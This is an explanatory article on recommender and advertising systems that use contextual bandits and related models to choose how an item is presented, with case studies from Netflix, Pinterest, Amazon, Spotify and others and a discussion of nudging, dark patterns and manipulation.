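# Recommender and Advertising Systems That Learn How to Present an Item to Get a Chosen Action

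## What it means to learn how an item is presented

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for each user from a very large stock of videos, products, news stories or songs. Advertising systems do much the same with paid messages, and *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (Zou and Sun, 2025) describes performance-driven online advertising as based on recommendation technology. Public debate mostly concerns which items these systems pick, but many services now also let software learn from what users do next how to present the chosen item. Netflix, for instance, chooses among several pieces of artwork for the same film.

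A booking site can show a hotel room at a fixed price with a photograph of the pool or of the bed, under the headline "Quiet, near the station" or "Only two left", in a large box or a small one, on Tuesday morning or Friday night. Each way of presenting the same item is a variant. Advertisers call a finished variant of an ad a creative.

### From a billion items to one picture

Large services cannot run their best model on every item they hold because they must respond within a few hundred milliseconds. Instead, a fast model retrieves a smaller set of candidates, and a slower model ranks them. On YouTube, retrieval cuts billions of videos to hundreds or thousands, according to Google's *Recommendation systems overview*. *MUSE* (2025), a paper on display advertising at the Chinese marketplace Taobao, gives a figure of about a thousand items for systems of this size. The retrieval model is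 deliberately cruder than the ranking model. As *OneMall* (2026) explains for the Chinese video and shopping app Kuaishou, retrieval uses features of the user and the item separately, while ranking also uses features that connect the two, such as the user's past purchases in the item's category.

Ranking orders the candidates, usually by how likely the user is to click or how long they will stay. Many services then re-rank the list for variety, fairness or revenue. *E2E-GRec* (2025) treats this as the last step of the pipeline.

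None of this settles what the winner looks like. At Pinterest, where ads sit in a grid of pictures, that is a decision of its own, and Hao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PinDCO*, describe how the company makes it. Once retrieval has returned some hundreds of candidate ads, the system looks up the available creatives for each one, which differ in image, title or layout. A small model discards the unpromising ones. A larger model then scores the rest, and it predicts only the difference that the creative makes:

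log-odds of a click = score of the ad + adjustment for the variant

The odds are the chance of a click divided by the chance of no click, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. Suppose the ranking model, which has no information about the variants, gives an ad a 5% chance of a click. Adding 0.1 to the log-odds for one picture raises that chance to about 5.5%, and subtracting 0.1 for another lowers it to about 4.5%, even though the advertiser and the product are the same.

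Engineers disagree about where in the pipeline this choice belongs. Feeding every variant into the ranking model multiplies the work of the stage that already needs the most computation, and running a separate stage before or after it adds delay. Pinterest runs the creative model in parallel with the ranking model. This saves time, but the system has to score variants for every candidate ad because the winner hasn't been chosen yet. The choices depend on the viewer. People with strong shopping intent more often see a layout with one main product and several smaller ones below it, and searches about architecture or design more often bring up a single large image.

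Besides image, title and layout, a service can vary the reason it gives for a recommendation ("because you watched…") or when it sends a notification. Jesse and Jannach (2020), in *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems*, point to Amazon's "Topseller" and "Amazon's Choice" labels, which highlight single products without changing the order of the list.

### The target action and how firms measure it

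The target action is whatever the system's operator wants users to do more often, such as click, play, buy or sign up. The operator uses records of that action to compute a number, called the reward, which the system is trained to maximize.

The most common measure is the click-through rate (CTR), the number of clicks divided by the number of times the item appeared. Google's *Clickthrough rate (CTR)* gives the example of 5 clicks from 100 showings, a CTR of 5%. A conversion is the action that the advertiser or shop ultimately wants, usually a purchase or a sign-up. The conversion rate is the number of conversions divided by the number of interactions with the ad. Google's *Conversion rate* gives the example of 50 conversions from 1,000 interactions, a rate of 5%. If the interactions are clicks and the conversions are sales, an ad with both rates at 5% makes an average of one sale per 400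 showings. If a new picture doubles the clicks by attracting people who will never buy, the CTR rises to 10%, the conversion rate falls to 2.5%, and the shop sells as much as before.

The chosen action depends on the business. Zou and Sun distinguish transaction-oriented systems, built to prompt purchases, bookings or subscriptions, from content-oriented ones, built to keep people reading, watching or listening. Content-oriented systems usually target engagement. *Better Feeds* (2025), a Knight-Georgetown Institute report by academics and former industry staff, uses the word for actions that users take on recommended items, including clicks, likes, comments and watch time. Services often combine several of these. In January 2026, the social network X released the code of its main feed with a description of a model that predicts the probability of various kinds of engagement with each post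 and ranks posts by a weighted combination of those probabilities (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026).

Engagement measures what users do. User welfare, meaning how well off people are by their own considered judgement, is a different quantity that log files do not record. The Knight-Georgetown group notes that predicted engagement suits the interests of companies that depend on advertising, and that those companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage.

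Firms run A/B tests to find out whether a new presentation works. They randomly assign users to two groups, show one group the old version and the other the new one, and compare the results. Because assignment is random, a difference too large to be noise must come from the change. Zou and Sun consider A/B testing a necessary part of applied work and included in their survey only methods that had been A/B tested on a live service.

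In Pinterest's A/B test, learned creative selection raised the click-through rate (CTR) across all ads by 3.09% in relative terms, which would move a CTR of 5% to about 5.15%. Among ads with several variants to choose from, the gain was 9.5%. Zou and Sun point out that at industrial scale even a 1% improvement can be worth a great deal of money.

In the same experiment, Hao and colleagues also tried two simpler selection methods, which raised ad clicks by 1.49% and 1.70%. Judged by ad clicks alone, all three methods would have looked successful, but the two simpler ones slightly reduced the number of sessions in which the user clicked, saved or otherwise responded to any ad or ordinary post. This was partly because a taller picture attracts more clicks and pushes its neighbours down the page. Pinterest's full system therefore penalizes tall variants, and with it the number of such sessions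 rose by 0.04%, which is close to zero but not a loss.

### Informing, nudging, dark patterns and manipulation

In the hotel room example, if there really are two rooms left, the label "Only two left" informs guests by giving them a fact relevant to their decision and leaving them to weigh it.

The way an item is presented may also be a nudge, a term that the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised in 2008. *‘Hypernudge’* (Yeung, 2016) gives their definition of a nudge as a feature of the choice architecture that "alters people's behaviour in a predictable way" while leaving every option open and economic incentives much the same. Choice architecture is the setting in which people decide. The standard example is a cafeteria that puts the fruit in front of the chocolate cake. *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge* (Mills, 2022) quotes their further condition that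 a nudge must be "easy and cheap to avoid". A scarcity label meets all these conditions. *Digital Nudging* (Schneider, Weinmann and vom Brocke, 2018) reports that most participants in a crowdfunding experiment chose whichever reward carried such a label.

If the hotel has forty empty rooms, the label is a dark pattern, an interface design that gets users to do what they would not have chosen if well informed and unpressured. Dark patterns can deceive users, but they can also work without a false statement, for example by hiding the button that declines an offer.

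Manipulation is harder to define, and philosophers disagree about how to do it. Yeung uses a liberal account, in which a decision is fully autonomous when a competent, informed person reaches it by deliberation and can justify it with reasons they endorse. An influence is manipulative when it is designed to bypass that process and exploit a known weakness in how people think. Because this definition depends on how the influence works, the cafeteria's layout can be manipulative too. If the fruit sells because it comes first in the line, and not because customers thought about their diet, even a benevolent manager has bypassed their reasoning. Yeung treats bad motives as a separate ground for complaint.

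Schneider and colleagues' work suggests an objection to Yeung's account. No interface is neutral, because something has to come first in the line, and if every arrangement sways people, swaying them cannot by itself be wrong. Yeung's account answers this by requiring that the exploitation be deliberate, so a manager who puts the fruit first by accident exploits nobody. That requirement is harder to apply when software chooses the arrangement. A system that tries twenty headlines and keeps the one with the most clicks may end up with one that exploits a weakness, although nobody set out to find such a headline. Whether that is manipulation depends on whether intending to get clicks, by whatever route, is intention enough, which Yeung's definition does not obviously settle.

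### Whose interest a nudge serves

Thaler and Sunstein meant nudges to benefit the people being nudged. They called the principle libertarian paternalism, meaning that people keep their freedom to choose while the designer helps them choose better than they otherwise would. Jesse and Jannach note that, on a strict reading of this principle, an airline website that steers travellers into paying for extras they don't need is not nudging them, and they are willing to call the practice a form of manipulation.

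Commercial practice uses the word "nudge" more loosely. Schneider and colleagues set out a cycle for designing digital nudges that starts from the organisation's goals, which for an online shop means higher sales. The designer then studies how users decide, picks a nudge and tests it. Schneider and colleagues add that steering people towards choices that harm them is unethical and may backfire. A learning system can take over much of the later work in this cycle, because it can discover from responses which variant succeeds without any theory of why, but the organisation still sets the goal. A system set to increase purchases will favour whatever increases them, and will account for the user's interest only as far as someone has built it into the reward. Google's *Scoring*, a teaching page for developers, warns that the choice of scoring function can lead to click-bait.

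Jesse and Jannach's catalogue of 87 nudging mechanisms, compiled from 63 academic papers, gives a sense of how much of this already goes on in recommendation. About half change the information people see, for example by rewording a description or making one attribute stand out. Another 23 change the structure of the decision, through defaults or the order of options. Eight help people follow through on their intentions, for instance with reminders, and 11 appeal to what other people do or feel. The word "nudge" had moved far enough from its original meaning that the catalogue includes optical illusions that make an option look better than it is.

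Jesse and Jannach's more interesting claim is that a recommendation is already a nudge, even with nothing added to it. A ranked list puts some options first, hides most of the others, saves effort, and often shows what other customers bought. The catalogue lists each of these as a separate mechanism. The argument is convincing if "nudge" means any predictable influence that leaves people free to choose. It is weaker under the original definition, because a shop's list need not serve the shopper, and they concede that a system that filters some options out entirely may not leave the user free to choose them.

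Jesse and Jannach found studies of only 18 of the 87 mechanisms in recommender systems. This count covers published research, so it is weak evidence of what companies do. Amazon was using its labels long before academics knew much about their effect. None of the papers Jesse and Jannach analysed asked participants whether they felt manipulated.

### The hypernudge

The cafeteria manager arranges the counter once, for everybody. Yeung coined the word "hypernudge" for influence that keeps changing, and she explains it by comparing a speed hump with Google Maps, neither of which compels anyone. The hump slows an ambulance as much as a speeding driver. Google Maps suggests a route to each driver and, if the driver ignores it, computes a new one from the car's current position and the traffic.

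In Yeung's account, data drive the process in three ways. The person's own behaviour and surroundings alter what that person sees next. The data also go back to the choice architect, who can store them and use them for other purposes. And trends across the whole population change what each individual sees. She adds that a speed hump affects a car or two at a time, whereas one change at Facebook can reach millions of people at once.

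Mills thinks the idea of a hypernudge needs a more precise definition. He doubts that a speed hump is a nudge, since ignoring one can damage the car, and he denies that personalisation is what turns a nudge into a hypernudge. His counterexample is a scheme that texted American high-school students about their financial aid applications, with different wording for those who had not started, those who were halfway through and those who had finished. The messages were personal, but they went out on a fixed schedule and depended on only one fact about each student. Mills reserves "hypernudge" for a "system of nudges which change over time and in response to feedback".

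Pinterest's creative selection comes close to that. It chooses a creative based on the user and context, then feeds the resulting engagement back to the model that makes the next choice. Yeung calls hypernudges extremely powerful, but she infers this from how they work and does not measure it. A rise of about 3% in ad clicks shows that a system can have much of the mechanism she describes and still not change what most people do.

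A system that learns how to present an item shows a particular variant because it produced the target action more often than the alternatives did. By contrast, a cafeteria manager who moves the fruit has a view about what is good for the customers, and a marketer who writes "Only two left" can at least explain why they chose those words. How does it affect people's choices and welfare when a presentation is chosen only because it produces the target action most often?

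## Learning from clicks which variant to show

A system has to show the variants to people to learn which one gets the most clicks. An A/B test is one way to do that, but many users see a worse variant while it runs. It also picks a single winner for everyone, which works poorly if different people respond to different variants.

Suppose a streaming service has two posters for the same film, one with a kissing couple and one with a comedian. Half of its viewers like romance and half like comedy, and they click at these rates:

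| | Romance fans | Comedy fans | All viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance poster | 12% | 4% | 8% |
| Comedy poster | 3% | 11% | 7% |
| Poster chosen by viewer | 12% | 11% | 11.5% |

In an A/B test across all viewers, the romance poster would win with a click rate of 8%, against 7% for the other one. The service would then show it to everybody, including the comedy fans, who are almost three times as likely to click the other poster. Choosing the poster for each viewer raises the click rate to 11.5%, which is 44% more clicks than showing everybody the romance poster.

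### How a contextual bandit works

A contextual bandit learns a rule like this while serving people. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler has to work out which of several machines with unknown payouts to play, while paying for every pull.

When a viewer opens the page, the system receives the context, a list of facts such as the viewer's watch history, country and device, and the time of day. It chooses one poster and observes the reward, for example 1 for a click and 0 for no click. It then updates its estimate of how well that poster does with that kind of viewer, and uses the new estimate for the next choice.

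Learning is difficult because the system receives a reward signal only for the poster it showed. *Artwork Personalization at Netflix* (Basilico, 2018) compares this with supervised learning. If an image classifier labels a dog as a cat, supervised training gives it the correct label, "dog", whereas a bandit algorithm gets only a zero and still has to find out which label would have earned a one.

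Regret is the standard measure of what this ignorance costs:

regret of one showing = click rate of the best poster for this viewer − click rate of the poster shown

Each time a comedy fan gets the romance poster, the regret is 11% − 4% = 7 percentage points, so a thousand such mistakes lose about 70 clicks. Bandit methods try to keep the total regret small. Nobody can measure it exactly outside a simulation, because the true click rates are unknown.

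### Why the system has to show posters that look worse

A system that always shows each viewer the poster with the best record so far can settle on the wrong one, because early records are mostly luck. If ten comedy fans see the comedy poster, there is a 31% chance that none of them clicks. If that happens and the romance poster then gets a single click from a comedy fan, the system will show comedy fans only the romance poster from then on. The comedy poster's record stays at zero out of ten, and no one can detect the mistake from the data.

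*Explore, Exploit, and Explain* (McInerney, Lacker and colleagues, 2018), a talk about Spotify's home page, gives a similar calculation for two equally good items. If both have a true click rate of 10%, then after ten showings each they will have the same number of clicks only 31.3% of the time. Otherwise, a system that always picks the item with more clicks will prefer one of them purely by chance.

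The remedy is exploration, which means showing some variants that do not currently look best. *A Practical Algorithm for Feature-Rich, Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2026) points out that the popular neural-network designs do not explore and can get stuck on a poor rule, which matters more when users' behaviour changes. The problem is worse for ads, because generative AI has made new creatives almost free to produce while few people still see each one. Han, Moparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Creative Pre-Ranking*, argue that any stage that selects which creatives go forward also determines which ones the system ever gathers evidence about.

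Exploration means showing some viewers a poster that the system expects to do worse. In December 2017, Chandrashekar, Amat and colleagues argued on Netflix's technology blog that the resulting loss is negligible for artwork, because exploration is spread across more than a hundred million members and each sees experimental images for only a small part of the catalogue. They added that the approach is less suitable for services where a bad choice does more harm.

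### Deciding when to explore

The crudest method is epsilon-greedy. With a small probability ε (epsilon) the system picks one of its K variants at random, and otherwise it shows the one with the best estimate:

chance of showing the best-looking variant = 1 − ε + ε/K

chance of showing each other variant = ε/K

With two posters and ε at 10%, viewers get the wrong poster 5% of the time even after the system has learned the right one. In the poster example, this lowers the click rate from 11.5% to 11.1%, where it stays until someone reduces ε. But the method is easy to run, and Hao and colleagues chose a version of it for Pinterest's ads partly to limit delay and serving costs.

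Epsilon-greedy wastes showings on variants that already have strong evidence against them. An upper confidence bound (UCB) method explores only variants whose click rates are still uncertain. It calculates a range that probably contains each variant's true click rate, then shows the variant whose range has the highest upper end.

Basilico gives an example with three images. Members have played the title 2 times out of 4 with the first image, 0 out of 2 with the second and 1 out of 3 with the third. The 95% ranges for the play rates are 15–85%, 1–71% and 7–81%. The system shows the first image because its range has the highest upper end. If the member does not play the title, that range drops to 12–78%, and the system shows the third image next, even though its play rate is still lower than the first image's.

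To use context, the system needs a range for each variant and each kind of viewer. The usual method, LinUCB, gets it from a linear model. Rath, Stiegler and colleagues (2026), in *Designing for the Next Click*, describe its use at the American retailer Target, with this score for a variant a:

score = xᵀθₐ + α √(xᵀ Aₐ⁻¹ x)

Here x is the context written as a list of numbers, and θₐ holds the weights that the system has learned for the variant, so the first term is the predicted click rate. The matrix Aₐ keeps a tally of the contexts in which the system has already shown the variant. The second term is therefore large in unfamiliar contexts and shrinks as experience accumulates, and the operator sets its overall size with α. After a showing with reward r, the system updates its records:

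Aₐ ← Aₐ + x xᵀ,  bₐ ← bₐ + r x,  θₐ = Aₐ⁻¹ bₐ

Aₐ starts as the identity matrix and bₐ as zeros. If the context says only whether the viewer is a romance fan or a comedy fan, all this reduces to something simple:

score = clicks / (n + 1) + α / √(n + 1)

where n is the number of times that this group has seen this poster. Take α = 0.5, and suppose comedy fans have seen the comedy poster 99 times with 11 clicks and the romance poster 3 times with none. The comedy poster scores 0.11 + 0.05 = 0.16. The romance poster scores 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, so the system shows it. After six more showings without a click its score is 0.158, and the comedy poster takes over.

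Thompson sampling replaces the range with a random draw. For each variant the system keeps a probability distribution over the true click rate, draws one value from each distribution, and shows the variant with the largest draw:

θₐ ~ Beta(1 + clicks, 1 + showings without a click);  show the variant with the largest θₐ

The Beta distribution covers rates between 0 and 1 and narrows as the counts grow. A variant with few showings has a wide distribution, so its draw is sometimes high enough for it to be shown. In Basilico's example the draws are 0.38, 0.18 and 0.59, so the third image is shown despite its middling record. Thompson sampling also has an advantage for a company that updates its model once a day, because it keeps exploring between updates, whereas a UCB method chooses the same variant for the same context until new data arrive.

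The two 1s in the formula are a starting guess that says almost nothing, and a new ad creative may never get enough showings to improve on it. Han and colleagues, who built their system for the games platform Roblox, start each creative from the record of its "parent", such as the campaign it belongs to:

estimated rate = (κμ + plays) / (κ + showings)

μ is the parent's rate, and κ is the number of showings at which the creative's own record counts as much as the parent's. If μ is 5% and κ is 200, a new creative with 2 plays from 10 showings gets an estimate of 5.7% instead of its raw rate of 20%. Roblox calculates κ from its historical logs. The system then makes one Thompson draw per creative and sends a shortlist to the main ranking model.

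When Han and colleagues replayed past traffic, these shortlists raised the predicted share of users who enter the advertised game by 8.14%, compared with 2.80% for random shortlists of the same size. These figures are based on a model's predictions, not counted plays, but Roblox put the system into production after a live A/B test.

### Netflix's artwork

Netflix is the founding large-scale case of a system learning how to present items. For a title such as *Stranger Things*, its engineers had already used non-contextual bandits to search for the single image that earned the most plays. In their 2017 post, Chandrashekar and colleagues reported that the company now chose the image for each member, and called this its first project to personalise how it recommends as well as what it recommends.

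Their example, which closely resembles the two posters above, is *Good Will Hunting*. Someone who has watched many romantic films might see Matt Damon with Minnie Driver, while someone who has watched many comedies might see Robin Williams. Artists supply up to a few dozen images per title, and Netflix uses a model instead of hand-written rules to match them to members. The model predicts how likely a member is to play and enjoy the title if shown a given image.

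The system has less to learn from when it chooses artwork than when it chooses which titles to recommend. A home page shows many titles at once, so a member who plays one shows a preference for it over the others. But each title appears with only one image, so a play gives feedback on that image alone. The member might have played the title because of the image, or because the recommendation was good and they would have played it with any image. Basilico calls this the attribution problem.

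Netflix measures an image by its take fraction, the number of good-quality plays divided by the number of times the image appeared. Any image of a popular show will have a high take fraction, so Netflix adds controlled randomness to its choices to separate the effect of the image from that of the title. If chance decides which members see the *Good Will Hunting* image with Robin Williams, the people who would have watched the film anyway are spread evenly across its images, and a difference in take fraction must come from the images. The engineers also stop the image from changing too often, because a member who sees different images on different days may not recognise the film, and if they do play it, Netflix cannot tell which image led them to do so.

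Randomising images cannot show whether the title needed promoting in the first place. Kawale and Chow, in *A Multi-Armed Bandit Framework for Recommendations at Netflix*, took up that question in 2018 for the billboard, the large banner at the top of the home page. They estimated the uplift, meaning the change in the chance of an action caused by showing something, compared with not showing it:

uplift = chance of a play with the billboard − chance of a play without it

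Suppose the billboard raises the chance that a viewer plays an obscure title from 2% to 8%, and a famous one from 20% to 22%. A system that maximises plays from the billboard will choose the famous title, although most of those viewers would have found it in another row. A system that maximises uplift will choose the obscure title. The take rate, the usual measure of success, can include plays that the system did not cause, and in Kawale and Chow's data the uplift rule scored lower on it because it gave the space to lesser-known titles.

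Netflix's A/B test compared personalised artwork with the best single image for everyone. Chandrashekar and colleagues reported "a significant lift in our core metrics" without giving a number, and Netflix extended the system to all members. The gain was larger for titles the member had never interacted with, which makes sense, since people learn little from a picture about a show they already know.

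Netflix published figures for a newer version in August 2026. The older models treated each image as an arbitrary label, so a new image started with no useful history. *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (Kong, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) describes models that also use the image's content. A neural network called CLIP turns each picture into a list of 768 numbers, and similar pictures get similar lists. If a member has often responded to artwork with a particular actor, the model can apply that pattern to an image nobody has clicked yet.

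Netflix had also trained a separate model for each of five image shapes, and it merged them into one. Neither change helped measurably by itself, but together they raised the company's main measure of discovery by 0.127% in an A/B test. During the launch of a new television home screen, which made a rarely used image shape the most common one, the gain was 0.233%, and streaming hours rose by 0.184%. Kong and colleagues calculate that this would come to roughly 350 million hours a year. That is a large total, but the effect on a typical member is tiny. These gains are over an earlier personalised system, so they do not measure the full effect of personalised artwork.

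The system now does most of the work before anyone opens the app. Once a day it selects an image for each of the roughly 500 titles that a profile is most likely to be shown. For all other titles, it uses the image that does best across all members.

### Testing a new rule on old data

Netflix's live tests of the merged artwork model ran for at least four weeks, and no company can test every idea live for that long. Off-policy evaluation instead uses logged data to estimate how a different rule for choosing variants, called a policy, would have performed. The data has to come from a system that randomised its choices.

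Replay is the simplest way to estimate how a new rule would perform. Kawale and Chow start with a log in which the system picked every option with equal probability. For each entry, they check which option the new rule would have picked. If it matches what the person saw, they keep the entry; otherwise they discard it. The share of kept entries that led to a play is an unbiased estimate of the new rule's performance. They keep about half of the log when there are two posters, but only one entry in thirty when there are thirty images, so replay needs a lot of data.

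Most logs are not uniformly random, because companies prefer to show what works. Inverse propensity scoring corrects for this by weighting each matching entry by one divided by the probability, or propensity, with which the old system made that choice:

estimated reward = (1/N) × sum over matching entries of (reward / propensity)

N is the number of entries in the log, including those that do not match. Suppose in the poster example the old system showed every viewer the romance poster with probability 0.8 and the comedy poster with probability 0.2. The log has 1,000 showings, half of them to each kind of viewer, and viewers clicked at exactly the true rates. The old system got 78 clicks, a rate of 7.8%. The operator wants to know what the click rate would have been if the system had chosen the poster by kind of viewer.

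The matching entries are 400 romance fans who saw the romance poster, with 48 clicks, and 100 comedy fans who saw the comedy poster, with 11 clicks. Simply pooling them gives 59 clicks from 500 showings, or 11.8%, which is slightly too high because romance fans are over-represented. The weighted estimate is

(48/0.8 + 11/0.2) / 1,000 = (60 + 55) / 1,000 = 11.5%

which is the true value, although the old system never used this rule.

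The weakness is in the second term, where each comedy click counts five times. If those 100 showings had by chance received 15 clicks instead of 11, which would not be unusual, the estimate would have been 13.5%. A click on a variant that the old system chose one time in a hundred would count a hundred times.

Doubly robust estimation reduces this noise with the help of a model that predicts clicks. It begins with the model's prediction for the new rule and uses the log only to correct the model's errors:

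estimated reward = average predicted reward of the new rule + (1/N) × sum over matching entries of ((reward − predicted reward) / propensity)

Suppose the model correctly predicts a 12% click rate for romance fans shown the romance poster but predicts 9% for comedy fans shown the comedy poster, for an average of 10.5%. Among the 100 matching comedy fans, it predicted 9 clicks and there were 11, so the correction is (2/0.2)/1,000, or one percentage point, and the estimate is again 11.5%. The method is called "doubly" robust because it gives the right answer on average if either the propensities or the predictions are right. It is usually steadier because the large weights now multiply only the model's errors.

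Practitioners disagree on how far to rely on offline evaluation. Rath and colleagues at Target call offline comparison of bandit algorithms "inherently infeasible", since a log holds rewards only for what the deployed system chose, and they go straight to live tests. Kong and colleagues at Netflix use inverse propensity scoring as their main offline measure. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the two companies explore. Target uses LinUCB, which contains no randomness, so at any moment the alternatives to its choice have a probability of zero, and no weighting of the log can recover their outcomes. Netflix sets aside a small share of traffic for random choices and records the exact probability of each one.

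That traffic seems to have been worthwhile. When Netflix compared two ways of representing video previews, the offline estimates were gains of 0.332% and 0.380%, and the live tests showed gains of 0.187% and 0.193%, in the same order. The live gains are so close that the matching order is weak evidence, though both methods did beat the old system, as predicted. The offline gains were about twice as high as the live ones. Offline estimates and live tests measure different things, but Basilico had reported a similar shrinkage in 2018 and explained it by competition, since titles still compete for viewers' time even if they all get more attractive pictures.

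### Layouts, reasons and reminders

These methods work for more than pictures, and other companies soon applied them to whole pages and to text. A page is harder because each part that varies multiplies the number of possible layouts. *An Efficient Bandit Algorithm for Realtime Multivariate Optimization* (Hill, Nassif and colleagues, 2017) describes a message on Amazon's website that promoted one of the company's services. The message had a title, an image, a list of bullet points, a button for accepting and a link for declining. The image had three versions and each of the other parts had two, which makes 48 layouts.

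One could treat each layout as a separate variant, but then a showing of one layout teaches the system nothing about the other 47. One could also choose each part separately and miss the possibility that a certain title works only beside a certain image. Amazon's model gives a weight to each part and to each pair of parts, and ignores combinations of three or more:

score of a layout = base weight + sum of the weights of its parts + sum of the weights of its pairs

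A standard curve turns the score into a probability of purchase. A page with five parts and eight versions of each has 32,768 possible layouts, but only 640 pairs of versions from different parts. The system chooses a layout by Thompson sampling, which draws a random value for each weight. To avoid scoring every layout, it starts from a random one and improves one part at a time until no single change raises the score. It repeats this search from several starting points, because a single search can stop at a layout that no single change would improve but that isn't the best overall.

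After 12 days the winning layout was selling 21% better than the median layout and 44% better than the worst. Hill and colleagues estimated that a conventional test of all 48 layouts would have taken 66 days. The experiment did not include a page made by a good designer, so the 21% measures only the gain over the median of 48 automatic combinations. A simpler system that chose each part separately found the same winner, and settled on it in three days instead of nine, so considering pairs of parts did not matter in this case. On the mobile version of the page, the pairs did have a statistically significant effect.

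Spotify's 2018 system, Bart, chose which explanations to show with its recommendations. The app's home page arranges music in rows called shelves, each with an explanation of why its contents are there. The best explanation may depend on the listener and the item, and fifty playlists with ten explanations make 500 combinations. McInerney and colleagues used a model that, like Amazon's, learns from interactions between features, so that evidence about one combination carries over to similar ones. Bart filled each shelf and then ordered the shelves, exploring at both steps. It recorded its propensities, which let the engineers correct the training data for the system's own past choices. Among Bart's limitations, they listed uncertainty about whether its reward approximates user satisfaction.

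Reminders add a further complication, which Yancey and Settles addressed at the language-learning app Duolingo in 2020. The company writes a set of practice reminders, and the bandit's reward is a completed lesson. Some reminders suit only certain learners, such as those with a long run of daily practice, who would probably do their lesson whatever the message said. If the system compares a reminder for that group with all the others, it will seem more effective than it is. This is the attribution problem again, and Duolingo solves it differently, by comparing each reminder only with others sent to the same type of learner.

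The other complication is that a reminder works less well on a learner who has seen it recently. Duolingo confirmed this by analyzing about 200 million reminders, for which it had recorded whether the learner did a lesson within two hours. An ordinary bandit finds the best option and repeats it, which would make that reminder less effective. The engineers therefore lowered the score of any reminder that a learner had seen recently and let the score recover over time, following the same forgetting curve that the app uses to schedule vocabulary. Duolingo reported that more learners completed lessons more often, and that the system brought back tens of thousands of new learners.

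The Amazon, Spotify and Duolingo systems date from 2017 to 2020, but the algorithms have changed less since then than the models around them. Roblox uses Thompson sampling and Pinterest uses epsilon-greedy. Target's LinUCB system selects and orders 7 of 18 possible recommendation panels on product pages, and receives a reward of 1 when a user clicks a panel. In a live test lasting almost two weeks, Rath and colleagues found that the system got 4.9% more clicks than a fixed order on the website and 2.4% more in the app. Completed orders rose by 2.8% on the website but by only 0.23% in the app, so most of the extra clicks in the app did not lead to a sale.

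Spotify's *Why We Use Separate Tech Stacks for Personalization and Experimentation*, from January 2026, explains why the company uses contextual bandits to personalise its app but not to run its experiments. It tests each bandit in an ordinary A/B test, as it would any other feature. Most bandits optimise a single metric, and one that maximised this week's listening time could do so by playing only songs that people already love, which would reduce discovery and their later satisfaction. The outcomes Spotify cares about most, such as whether a listener still uses the app after several weeks, also arrive too late for a method that depends on quick feedback.

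## Matching variants to individual viewers

A bandit that chooses between two posters can manage with a count of clicks for each kind of viewer. An advertising platform holds far more creatives than that, many of them new and with hardly any clicks, so it needs a model that can judge a picture from its content and from how similar viewers responded to similar pictures. Pinterest's PinDCO, which the company presented in September 2026, is a good system to take apart because Hao and colleagues describe each stage and report what happened when they removed some of them. (DCO stands for dynamic creative optimization, the trade's term for choosing the creative separately for each viewer.)

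### Inside Pinterest's creative selection

A lightweight model discards weak creatives before the main model scores the rest. It can be a set of rules, a bandit or a linear classifier, and it uses only a few features that Pinterest stores with the creatives. If nearly all of an ad's creatives look unpromising, it can keep just one and skip the later stages. Hao and colleagues found that the gain in clicks rises quickly as the system keeps more creatives per ad and then levels off, so fairly heavy pruning loses little of the gain.

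The main model has a separate neural network, called a tower, for each component of a creative: image, title and layout. Each tower receives the features of its own component, such as an image's colours or the size of the product in it, and features that belong to no single component. The model also uses the viewer's demographics, shopping intent and past activity, the time of day, and the device. A final layer combines the towers, so the model can learn that a title works with one image but not another.

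Pinterest separates the towers because images are harder to learn from than titles. If all the towers trained at the same pace, one could start memorising its training data before another had learned enough. The engineers therefore give each tower its own dropout rate, which is the share of the network that training switches off at random to discourage memorising. The model also uses each picture's past click rates among groups of users of several sizes, from narrow to broad. Rates from narrower groups are more specific to the viewer but noisier.

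The creative model outputs the log-odds adjustment to the ad's score. The ranking model already accounts for whether the viewer is likely to want running shoes, so the creative model only has to learn which photograph of the shoes does better. It can therefore use fewer features and a shallower network.

Next comes the penalty for tall pictures:

S = O × clip(1 − tanh(k(r − 1)), 0, 1)

O is the model's score for the creative and S is its final score. The formula only makes sense if O is positive, as a predicted click rate is. The ratio r is the creative's height divided by the height of the ad's original creative, and k sets how strict the penalty is. The function tanh is zero at zero and levels off at 1. "Clip" keeps the multiplier between 0 and 1, so a shorter creative keeps its full score but gets no bonus. With k = 1, a creative 20% taller than the original keeps about 80% of its score,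 so it needs a raw score about 25% higher to outscore one of the original height. A creative 50% taller keeps 54%.

The engineers set k by replaying logged scores and checking how tall the winning creatives would have been. They can, for example, pick the k that produces a chosen average height. The choice is partly subjective, because the formula doesn't measure how many clicks a tall picture takes from its neighbours.

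The last step is epsilon-greedy exploration, which sometimes shows a randomly chosen variant. When the engineers trained the model without data from these random showings, but with the same total amount of data, its offline accuracy gain fell from 0.171% to 0.164%.

In the live test, the full system left the number of sessions with a click, save or other response almost unchanged. That number fell by 0.24% when Pinterest used the lightweight model alone, and by 0.12% with an earlier published method that has no size penalty. Among ads with several creatives, the full system raised CTR by 9.5% with the penalty and 9.8% without it. Even with the penalty, the average height of these ads rose by 5.2%, compared with 7.2% without it, so some of the extra clicks may come from bigger pictures rather than better matches. Pinterest had previously picked creatives by a simple rule for everybody, so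 the 3.09% rise in CTR across all ads also includes any gain from finding pictures that do better with all viewers. The experiment doesn't separate that from the gain from personal matching.

### Who will act, and whom a nudge will change

Hao and colleagues use "incremental" click rate to mean an adjustment to the prediction for the same ad. It does not measure uplift, which Netflix estimated for its billboard and which is the difference in outcome between showing something and not showing it. Even very accurate predictions of who will act can contain no information about uplift.

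Suppose a shop can afford 1,000 reminders and has two groups of 1,000 customers.

| | Buy without a reminder | Buy with a reminder | Uplift | Extra sales from 1,000 reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular customers | 20% | 21% | 1 point | 10 |
| Occasional customers | 5% | 10% | 5 points | 50 |

A model that predicts who will buy after a reminder selects the regular customers, because 21% of them buy after one, compared with 10% of occasional customers. The shop can then report 210 sales from 1,000 reminders, although 200 of those buyers would have bought anyway. If it reminds the occasional customers instead, it can report only 100 sales, but total sales across both groups are 300 instead of 260.

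The problem goes away if the shop has already decided to contact a customer and is only choosing the wording. The customer's chance of buying with no message at all is the same whichever wording the shop picks, so it cancels out:

uplift of A − uplift of B = chance of buying with A − chance of buying with B

Pinterest makes this kind of choice when it selects among the creatives of a single ad. Uplift matters for the decisions around that choice, such as which ad gets the space and who sees any ad.

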